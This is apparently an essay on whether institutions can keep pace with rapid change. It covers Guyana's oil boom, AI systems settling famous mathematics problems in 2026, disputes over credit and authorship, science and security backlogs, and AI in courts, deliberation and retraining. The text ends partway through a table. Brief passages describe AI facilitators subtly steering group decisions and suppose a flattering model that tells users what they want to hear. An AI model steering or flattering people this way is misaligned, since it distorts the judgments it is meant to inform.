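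These figures greatly exaggerate how fast daily life changed. Oil makes up about three-quarters of the economy, but relatively few people pump it, more than a hundred miles offshore. Under the 2016 contract, Exxon and its partners can use up to 75% of the oil to recover their costs before splitting the rest equally with the government. With a 2% royalty, Guyana gets about 14.5% of the oil's value until the companies recover those costs. Outside the oil industry, output grew by 12.3% in 2023 and 13.1% in 2024. For most Guyanese, the boom therefore looks more like the slow version of the example country, growing at 10% a year, than the fast one.

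Prices rose less than one might expect. Inflation was 2% at the end of 2023 and 2.9% a year later, and the IMF saw no clear signs that the economy was overheating. Imports could meet much of the extra demand at a nearly fixed exchange rate. Price pressure has since increased. Kaieteur News' *Food prices fuel Guyana’s inflation* (2026) cites an Inter-American Development Bank estimate that food prices rose by 5.9% in early 2026. *Guyana Plans ‘Norway on Steroids’ to Avoid Oil’s Resource Curse* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Energy Connects, describes sharp increases in food and housing costs. The public-sector minimum wage had risen by 37% since 2021 to $478 a month, which over a year is less than a fifth of output per person.

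So many Guyanese emigrated that the country's population was smaller in 2012 than in 1980. Now Venezuelans and Cubans are arriving to fill vacancies, especially in construction. Their work probably holds down building costs, but they also need homes, and housing is getting more expensive.

Public administration had the most trouble keeping up. The government quadrupled its budget in five years. It opened a long bridge over the Demerara River, but a gas-fired power station near the capital was more than two years late by February 2026 and blackouts were still common. The station's budget had grown to around $2 billion. President Irfaan Ali defended doing everything at once, saying "we are behind time."

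Guyana audits Exxon's costs, which reduce the country's share of the oil. Auditors questioned $214 million of the $1.6 billion the company spent from 1999 to 2017. Kaieteur News' *IMF urges Govt. to tighten oversight of oil spending, resolve outstanding audits* (2026) reports that more than five years later the two sides still could not agree on an expert to settle the dispute, and were waiting for the International Chamber of Commerce to choose one. The next audit covered $7.2 billion spent in only three years, nearly thirty times as much per year as in the first, and the auditors found another $65 million that they thought Exxon had wrongly charged to Guyana. That audit and a third, the largest so far, also remain unfinished. Speed doesn't explain all of the delay, since a rich company has reasons to contest a finding at any pace, but spending grew much faster than the country's capacity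 to check it.

It is unclear how widely Guyanese have shared in the gains. Kaieteur News' *Govt. deliberately hiding poverty statistics in oil rich Guyana* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg column that found no official estimate of poverty for the boom years. Some local economists put the rate at 18 to 20%, and the IDB put it at 58%. The columnist suspected that the government feared giving the opposition an argument. The finance minister, Ashni Singh, replied that poverty also depends on access to health care, education and sanitation, and that this access had reached record levels.

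The highest estimate of poverty in Guyana is out of date. *Ten Findings about Poverty in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Chang, Evans and Rivas Herrera, 2024) found that more than half of Guyanese lived on less than $6.85 a day, after adjusting for local prices. But that figure comes from a 2021 labour survey carried forward to 2023, so it misses most of the boom. The World Bank's estimate at the time relied on a survey from 1998, and the government took three years to publish even a preliminary report of the 2022 census. When a country's economy triples in three years, its statistics can be badly out of date by the time they are published, which makes it hard for voters to judge the change while they can still influence it.

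This is mostly ignorance of facts and would disappear with better data. How much of the money to save for future generations is less settled. Norway produced its first oil in 1971 and made its first payment into its oil fund in 1996, after 25 years of argument and experience. Guyana passed a law for a similar fund before production began, replaced the law in 2021, and raised the limit on withdrawals in 2024. By the end of 2025 the fund held about $3.4 billion, roughly half of what the oil companies had paid in. The government is also giving money directly to citizens, including a new universal cash grant of $500 that the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported in 2026. Guyana copied the institution in a few years, much as East Germany copied western law, but its politicians are still working out how to use it.

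Guyana's oil boom has not ended elections, as many people had feared it would. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll chose Guyana as a case where the theory of a political "resource curse" most strongly predicts authoritarianism and conflict. The March 2020 election, the first after oil production began, led to a five-month dispute over the count before Ali took office. He won a second term in 2025.

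Guyana could have grown more slowly by delaying oil production. Oil can be left for later in a way that treating a child with malaria cannot, although it may be worth less if the world moves to other fuels. Guyanese life expectancy was only 66 in 2022, so postponing money for hospitals would also have harmed people. But Guyana does not have to spend oil money as fast as it earns it. In October 2026 the IMF advised the government to save more of any extra revenue if oil prices stayed high, taking into account how much spending the country could absorb. A fund lets a country take the income quickly and build at the pace its engineers and auditors can manage, but only if the government leaves the money there, and in 2025 Guyana's government withdrew nearly everything that came in.

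## What has rapid AI progress done to mathematics and science?

Guyana's auditors fell behind over several years of growth, while mathematicians had about seven months to adjust. Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including one that was 167 years old. Almost everyone in the field had long wanted such problems solved. David Hilbert drew up a famous list of them in 1900, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven.

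- In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but it can grow faster than he thought. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.
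- On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down by producing infinite speeds. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.
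- Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating this number can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts.
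- On 24 November, OpenAI settled how quickly a computer can multiply two large square grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for grids *n* numbers wide. The best possible method takes about *n*^2.25, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). For grids 1,000 numbers wide, that is roughly 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, leaving aside constant factors. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.
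- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Spinning a globe moves almost every point in it, but points on the axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed one that does not, in a five-page paper described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

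Opinions about AI's ability went out of date within weeks. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still said AI models were nowhere near the level of experienced academic mathematicians, and mentioned Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, described putting off a blog post about AI one week because of news about Fermat's Last Theorem, and the next because of news about Navier–Stokes.

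### Who gets the credit?

The Navier–Stokes announcement started an argument the same day. Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen that work, and Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any tie to other research. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months. According to Live Science, the company said those prompts could not have influenced its model.

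Much of this disagreement is about facts. Mathematicians already agree that nobody may take a colleague's unpublished proof, so the old rule would cover that if it had happened, but they have no such clear rule for rumours. Suppose a research group hears that a rival is making progress on a problem with a certain method. Ten years ago, the group would still have needed months or years to make the method work, and most people would have given it credit for doing so. With thousands of AI agents, it might need four days, and the rumour could be worth almost as much as the work that followed. If mathematicians come to believe this, they may stop talking about unfinished work at conferences.

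There is more confusion about authorship than about credit. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that the companies sign their papers differently. OpenAI lists only "OpenAI", Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers and their academic co-authors. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI researcher defended the company's practice by saying the unit distance result was an achievement of the whole company. Most publishers don't allow AI tools to be authors, because the tools can't take responsibility for a paper.

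The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) took the publishers' side, stating that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that nobody should give them to automated systems. Thousands of mathematicians signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. But Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, pointed out that nobody had credited the unit distance solution to any human, and he thought nobody should. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, acknowledged in *Quick clarification on authorship* that human-only authorship is a political position and does not follow from the concept of an author.

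David Holmes, another member of the Leiden group, told Quanta Magazine that authorship had always combined several roles: having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it, taking the blame for mistakes, and earning a reputation from it. As long as the same people did all of this, nobody had to decide which part made them authors. Alexander's rail map shows the same pattern, with several routes that coincide until the line divides. Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end of the Riemann proof. He can take responsibility for the result, but experts could not make sense of his outline of the argument. This is further evidence for premise 3, that people have no settled judgment about some results of fast change.

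A new preprint server, Hexagon, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper, often under the words "Contributed by", and to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper the person understands. This is a quick and sensible response, but it relies on contributors being honest. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, and Johannes Schmitt, also of the Leiden group, told Quanta that some authors hide theirs.

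Even honest disclosure would not protect credit for older human work. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, notes that mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the results behind those. If an AI proof relies on a theorem from 1990 and later mathematicians cite only the AI proof, the person who proved the theorem gradually stops receiving credit. This also happened before AI, when one human proof replaced another as the standard reference, but the newer proof had a human author who could acknowledge the earlier work.

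### Students and referees

A doctorate often takes about five years. Litt (2026) observed in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. A student who began in 2023 therefore chose a career when AI was hardly a competitor, and may finish when AI has most of the abilities a thesis used to demonstrate. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

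Suppose a student has worked on a problem for two years when a company posts the solution. OpenAI released hundreds of papers on 6 October alone. The student has still learned a great deal, but a hiring committee that counts theorems will find none. The supervisor also has to choose a new problem, which may be too hard for a student if AI can't solve it and may no longer count as research if AI can. The student has the same complaint as the young man who trained to read X-rays, and it is just as unclear who owes the student anything.

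Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists, including him, said they often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gave an example from his childhood. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, and these gaps grow by 12, 18 and 24, rising by 6 each time. This did not prove the theorem, but it helped him understand such sequences much better when teachers later explained them. A child who asked an AI for the answer would have missed this. 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, reported for a Korean news site that Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, feared today's undergraduates would miss out in the same way.

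Etingof and Gerovitch would judge young mathematicians more by talks, discussions and oral examinations than by papers. These already exist and are good tests of understanding, but they take up senior mathematicians' time. Someone who can skim 200 applicants' publication lists in a day can't hold a serious conversation with each applicant.

Refereeing has become easier in one way. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, and the paper came out in 2005. Volunteers checked the Riemann proof overnight. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that they still have to make sure the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind. This is a far smaller job than reading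 the proof.

The proof is practically unreadable. Alpöge's attempt to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A referee who read 50 pages every day would need almost 14 years. Journals have usually asked referees whether a paper is correct, what is new in it and whether it matters, and a Lean check answers only the first question.

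Most papers don't come with a Lean proof. The Leiden group warned that AI can produce arguments that look right but are wrong, and that this was already putting pressure on referees. In the Korean report, the mathematician Sang-il Oum described a growing number of papers by people who used AI to settle some small problem and don't understand the mathematics. Such a paper may take an afternoon to write, but a referee still has to read it to find any mistakes.

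### Mathematicians who welcome the change

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would age badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he compared famous problems with finding a ship's longitude, which once took great skill but is now trivial with satellite navigation, and nobody mourns the lost skill. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them became unconditional on 20 November, although nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis holds.

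The comparison with navigation is weaker for problems like the unit distance conjecture, because few people needed to know how many pairs of points in a finite set can lie one unit apart in the way a captain needs to know where the ship is. Mathematicians worked on the question largely for the ideas that an answer might require.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, said he feared for his own job, but argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that nobody should preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, Gualtieri (2026) hoped AI would let mathematicians question the entire literature and escape their narrow specialisms, though he accused the AI companies of trying to privatise science. Litt thought human understanding could deepen even as new results came to depend on it less. But in *The End of Mathematics*, Litt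 (2026) also told a story in which AI surpasses every mathematician but progress stalls because universities never change what they reward. He did not expect this if the profession adapted.

### Too fast, or the wrong measure?

The medallists gave two explanations for the trouble without separating them. They complained that companies were announcing solutions too quickly for a proper write-up. A new proof used to go through years of talks and simplification before it reached a textbook. They also wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. On that view, the trouble would exist at any speed, because AI can now produce the solution without the understanding.

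The history of the two declarations supports the idea that the speed of change is a source of unfamiliarity. The Leiden group consulted other mathematicians for eight months, but their text describes AI as it was in May 2026, before almost all of the results listed above, so it was soon out of date. The medallists wrote theirs after about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult as widely. Six days later, Gowers explained why he could not sign the medallists' statement, which divided people who agreed on much of it.

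Volume matters as well as haste. Suppose that the experts in some field can study and simplify 20 AI papers a year, and that 300 arrive at once. Even if every paper is clearly written and no more follow, the last will wait 15 years. (Some mathematicians worry about the speed of AI for a different reason. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, introduced a letter on the subject from 42 mathematicians, but their concern was for humanity and not for mathematics.)

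The proxy explanation is a case of Goodhart's law. *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that mathematicians prized open problems partly because solving one was the easiest way to show that work was new and interesting. This test worked while only people could solve the problems. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, replied to the medallists that universities counted papers long before AI, and that it would be strange to blame machines for getting good at producing what universities rewarded.

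Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposed rewarding something new, which he called a motivated explanation. A proof usually begins with definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves. It may also start with a wrong idea and then repair it. It succeeds if readers feel they could have found the idea themselves. Sanderson conceded that no computer will ever check this the way Lean checks a proof. The test might also become a target in its turn, if AI learned to write explanations that merely felt enlightening.

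Gowers thought the medallists were wrong about the goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. For the second group, AI has taken over the activity itself rather than spoiling a measure of what they want. "Solving the great problems" could mean that the questions have answers or that people answer them, and until 2026 the two always happened together. The end state was therefore less familiar than it had looked, and some of the distress is about that state itself, regardless of how quickly mathematics reached it.

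An earlier computer proof offers a partial test of these explanations. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians complained that they learned little from the proof, but departments went on hiring and training people as before. So a single solution without understanding was not enough to disrupt the field. This fits both the explanation from speed and the proxy explanation, since a measure with one exception is still mostly reliable.

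Two results from late 2026 allow a better comparison of whether speed or missing understanding is the main problem. The Riemann proof, which runs to 17 million lines, and the five-page invariant subspace paper appeared twelve days apart. If the main problem is missing understanding, the short paper should trouble mathematicians much less once experts have worked through it. If the main problem is speed, both should trouble them about equally. Finding out will take a year or two of seminars and lecture courses.

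A pause would most clearly show whether the disruption to mathematics came from the speed of AI progress or from the loss of published theorems as a proxy for ability. If AI companies published no mathematics for two years, the backlog would shrink and people could agree on rules for authorship. But a published theorem would still be weak evidence of the submitter's ability, because everyone would know that a proof was available on request. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote that even if AI progress stopped now, nobody could practise mathematics in the old way. They are probably right, so the loss of the proxy explains the disruption better than speed does. Speed explains who was affected, since departments could have changed their standards before most of the affected students enrolled if the same abilities had taken thirty years to arrive. Departments would still have had to decide whether Claude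 can be an author.

### More ideas than experiments

Outside mathematics, few results can be checked by computer overnight. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This fits Amodei's account of what holds laboratories back.

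A longer backlog is not necessarily a loss. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a year and test 10, and with AI it has 60 and tests 15. Its backlog now grows by 45 ideas a year instead of 10, but it also runs 50% more experiments and has more ideas to choose from. The survey can't show whether this happened, because it recorded scientists' impressions and not the number of experiments they ran. Google sells AI, which is a reason for caution about the figure for hours saved, but it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlog.

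Nothing in these answers resembles the confusion over authorship. Laboratories and funding agencies have always had more ideas than money, and they know how to rank them, if imperfectly. The backlog looks like an ordinary adjustment problem that more equipment and technicians would reduce.

### Finding and repairing software flaws

A backlog is more dangerous in software security, because attackers can exploit a flaw while it waits to be repaired. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had about two months' head start, plus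 whatever time the safeguards added.

The public evidence doesn't establish that AI now finds security flaws faster than people can repair them. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. To show that discovery has overtaken repair, someone would have to count how many serious flaws were found, fixed and removed from working computers over the same months.

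Removal is often the slowest part of dealing with a software flaw. A programmer may write a fix in a day, but every organisation that uses the software then has to install it. In 2017, thieves broke into the American credit bureau Equifax through a flaw that had had a fix for about two months, and took the personal data of about 147 million people. A company that takes 30 days to install a fix is safe if attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts that to two days, the company is exposed for four weeks, even if nobody finds flaws any faster.

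Theft of this kind is a familiar harm, but security researchers also have customs that depend on the pace of their work. Many give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If other people's AI systems are likely to find the same flaw within a week, waiting 90 days leaves users unknowingly at risk, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. But if the maker receives a hundred such reports at once, its programmers may need more than 90 days to fix all the flaws.

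## Can AI speed up adjustment too?

A programmer facing a hundred reports of security flaws could ask an AI system to write the fixes. The systems that speed up technology might also draft laws, teach new trades, forecast the effects of a policy and help millions of people debate it. If adjustment sped up as much as change did, the argument from lag would fail. In the earlier model, cutting the institutions' time constant from ten years to one would reduce the gap after a ten-year change from 63 units to about 10. That is the same gap as if the time constant had stayed at ten years and the change had taken a century.

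In the early 2000s, Americans began to question whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were fair to older and more urgent patients. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that doctors and patients widely praised the new rules, but that reaching them took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. If AI had helped people reach the same rules in two years, patients would have had a fairer system 18 years sooner.

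Amodei hoped that people could "use AI itself to anticipate and prevent" the problems that rapid progress brings, provided the AI is safe, does not serve an oppressive government, and genuinely works on people's behalf. Even then, he wrote, success "is not guaranteed." In his earlier essay, he had suggested that AI could help judges apply vague legal standards more impartially, help citizens find compromises, and make sure people receive the public benefits they are entitled to. He was much less confident about these ideas than about his medical forecasts.

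### What can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some problems to later, more capable AI. For example, there is little point in spending more on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster. But some problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A leader might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the better AI that could have restored the balance of power. People can sometimes postpone a problem, for example by agreeing not to settle other star systems until they have had time to think. A government could also postpone selling public land, though some things, such as its citizens' old age, can't be postponed.

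Opportunities to act can also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may influence how many countries build drone armies later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and if the next lasts as long, it could remain in force through several compressed decades.

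Other preparations take years. Better AI might draft a treaty overnight, but governments would still have to agree to it. Leaders would rely partly on what they had learned before the change began, and many would have taken office before anyone knew what the job would involve. They might not use good advice even if they had it. Procurement and privacy rules can keep AI out of government offices, and politicians already choose advisers partly for their loyalty.

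Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain. For example, the United States and China might each promise to share the benefits if they are the first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share. A guaranteed fifth is then worth about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2, so a country with those odds should take the deal. Once it has won, agreeing to share would mean giving up a value of 1 for something smaller.

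The same reasoning applies to adjustment costs. Before the boom, families in the example country might agree to tax the biggest winners and compensate people who lose their livelihoods. By the boom's fifth year, the winners would know who they were and could afford to lobby against the tax. Even before the boom, the agreement would be harder to reach if landowners near the port could guess that they would do well. A later parliament could also repeal it.

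These arguments are strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse. Many of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples concern who holds power. Later AI could probably help repair a badly designed pension formula, but it may have no chance to undo a coup.

### Faster courts

Courts count their cases, so AI's effect on their work is easier to measure. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani laws and rulings, along with training in how to use it. A second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course. The training consisted of six 90-minute lectures, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and increased use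 of the tool fourfold compared with the general course.

In a district with a typical share of trained judges, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, so the faster work did not seem to make decisions worse. The gain in resolved cases is substantial for a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, but the trial courts had about 1.85 million cases pending in 2024. If all of the roughly 170 district courts improved as much, and courts otherwise kept pace with new cases, clearing the backlog would take about six years. JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, so a newer assistant might save more time. But the judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and they still had to hold hearings and examine witnesses.

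AI can also increase the work that reaches a court. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each uncontested debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases decided for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. They built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant documents. In a test with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate. But companies that buy debts may also use AI to file more claims, and if filings rose by a third, the court would save no time.

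Judges could use the time saved on checking to reconsider the rules. Several in Los Angeles were thinking about a stricter approach to hearsay, even though it would mean more work. But Worledge and colleagues warn that relying on complex software can make the law harder to change. A tool that helps a court apply today's rules could therefore slow its adjustment to new conditions.

AI has had less influence on what judges decide. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal courts, found that AI advice had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write laws, aiming to make lawmaking 70% faster. But the country has no elected parliament that can reject a law. Elsewhere, much of the time it takes to pass a law goes into persuading people who disagree.

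### Faster deliberation

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with opposing views find common ground. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election, then shows the group one or more of the leading statements. Members criticise the group's favourite, the system revises it, and they vote again.

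In the British experiments that Tessler and colleagues describe, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their groups ended up less divided. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a full round still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, think and write. *Habermolt* (2026) likewise argues that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work without reducing the effort required of participants.

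The experiments included a virtual citizens' assembly that covered nine questions in three one-hour sessions. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), it left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Part of its speed therefore came from skipping these steps.

AI may do more to increase the number of people who can take part. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. No human mediator could read and combine so many opinions. The idea still needs testing, and a statement that 1,000 people can accept may not contain much.

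### Faster learning

Retraining could be even more valuable, since slow movement out of declining jobs causes much of the harm to workers. In a Harvard physics course, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active classroom lesson, usually in less time. The benefit depends heavily on the design. When Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, the students' practice scores rose by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

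Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers. New workers with an AI assistant performed as well after two months as workers without one did after more than six, so they learned the job roughly three times as fast. If AI also tripled the rate at which Americans leave routine jobs, from 2.7% to 8.1% a year, 44% of the original workers would still be in those jobs after ten years, instead of 76%. But if a very fast change ended after three years, most of them (78%, instead of 92%) would still be there.

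Even a tripling is optimistic, because learning is only part of changing jobs. A welder who qualifies as an electrician in half the usual time still needs an employer with a vacancy, and perhaps a home in another town. AI may also take over the new job. In customer support, for example, AI can both teach the work and do it.

### Can AI settle a judgment?

A settled judgment has to survive both argument and experience, and AI can supply arguments very quickly. If each of the thirty unanswered questions in the earlier example took three 15-minute rounds of mediated discussion, a citizen could discuss them all in 22.5 hours. Argument alone may be enough when it shows that a new case is really an old one, as with the pensioner swindled by a faked video.

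AI can also spread experience that somebody already has. The example country could learn in its first week how South Korea's welfare rules failed parents whose children did not support them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 181 people. In two days, an AI interviewer collected more than 90 spoken accounts of people's lives and work. Participants who explored these accounts considered decisions on issues such as the minimum wage more legitimate, even when those decisions went against their preferences. They did not consistently become more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

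But no interviewer can collect experience that nobody has had yet. In the second year of a new pension, AI could forecast its finances for decades ahead, but it could not ask families how twenty years without depending on one another had changed them. Simulated families are a poor substitute, because a simulation may produce plausible reactions for the wrong reasons. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared discussions among AI-simulated citizens with a real deliberative poll, in which a representative group of citizens studies an issue before giving its views. The simulated citizens could appear to change their minds without being influenced by one another's arguments.

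Suppose each of the thirty questions takes five years to settle, two for argument and three for living with the results. During a ten-year transition, about fifteen questions would be open at any time. If AI eliminated the two years of argument, that number would fall to about nine, but a thirty-year transition without AI would have only about five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI could help a great deal without making fast change as manageable as slow change.

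### When advice changes the judgment

Advice from AI can also alter the opinions it is supposed to inform. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked to one of six AI models, most of them about a policy topic and the rest about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average, had changed their views. Opinions generally moved in similar directions to those in earlier deliberative polls, which suggests that the influence was often informative. Unlike the polls, though, the AI conversations didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The similar results also don't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons, or that the changes would last.

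AI can steer a group even when it seems neutral. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide real money among charities after five-minute discussions. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed. One type of facilitator lowered the average share given to a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points, apparently because facilitators repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more legitimate. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the conversation was no more evenly divided among them.

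Teachers, newspapers and friends also change people's judgments, so influence alone is no reason to reject the advice. A more serious problem is that many people may take the same advice. The six models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment had very similar effects. If a million newly rich daughters asked such models what they owed their parents, and most were told "a fixed share of your pay", a custom could form within a month. Their agreement would be weaker evidence for the custom than if the families had tried different arrangements and reached the same view. A flattering model might instead give each daughter the answer she wanted, which would leave the question as open as before.

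### Consent at machine speed

If people are too slow, AI agents could decide for them. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines agents that could vote for their owners. People already delegate decisions in similar ways. Members of parliament pass laws that few of their constituents have read, and a person can sign a power of attorney without foreseeing every decision it will cover. In a 2024 survey cited in the second paper, more than 60% of respondents said they would accept a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Voters may be less willing in practice. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, won 516 votes in 2022, fewer than in an earlier election.

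An agent has to predict what its owner would want, and the models in the study did this more accurately for people who were younger, more liberal and more educated. If the same were true in the example country, agents would be least reliable for old farmers, whose lives might change the most. An agent would also have to answer new questions using opinions its owner formed under the old conditions, and the owner might think differently after living under the new ones.

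The owner can correct some of these mistakes later. If a farmer's agent accepts a two-year trial of a new pension, the farmer can try it and then vote against renewing it. But if the agent agrees in a few seconds to sell the farm, there may be a factory on the land before the farmer knows whether the sale was a mistake.

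## What would a slower pace cost, and who could set it?

The farmer could have avoided a mistake by telling the agent to wait a year before selling. But if patients had to wait a year for a cancer treatment, some would die in the meantime. How many depends on whether slowing AI would make the treatment reach them later.

### The price of one year

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and infectious diseases kill roughly 7 million. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, but doctors don't record extreme poverty as a cause of death, so child deaths serve as a rough measure of how many people it kills. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, and about 4 million of them would survive if every country had the death rates of rich ones.

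The cost of a delay is then

*lives lost = D × e × d*

where *D* is the number of deaths a year, *e* is the share that a remedy would prevent once everyone who needs it can get it, and *d* is how many years later it reaches them. The table uses Amodei's forecast of a 95% fall for cancer and applies the same figure to infectious disease. It also assumes that ending extreme poverty would bring child deaths down to the rich-country rate.

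| Cause | Deaths a year | Lives lost if the remedy reaches people a year later | Lives lost if it reaches them three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10 million | 9.5 million | 2.4 million |
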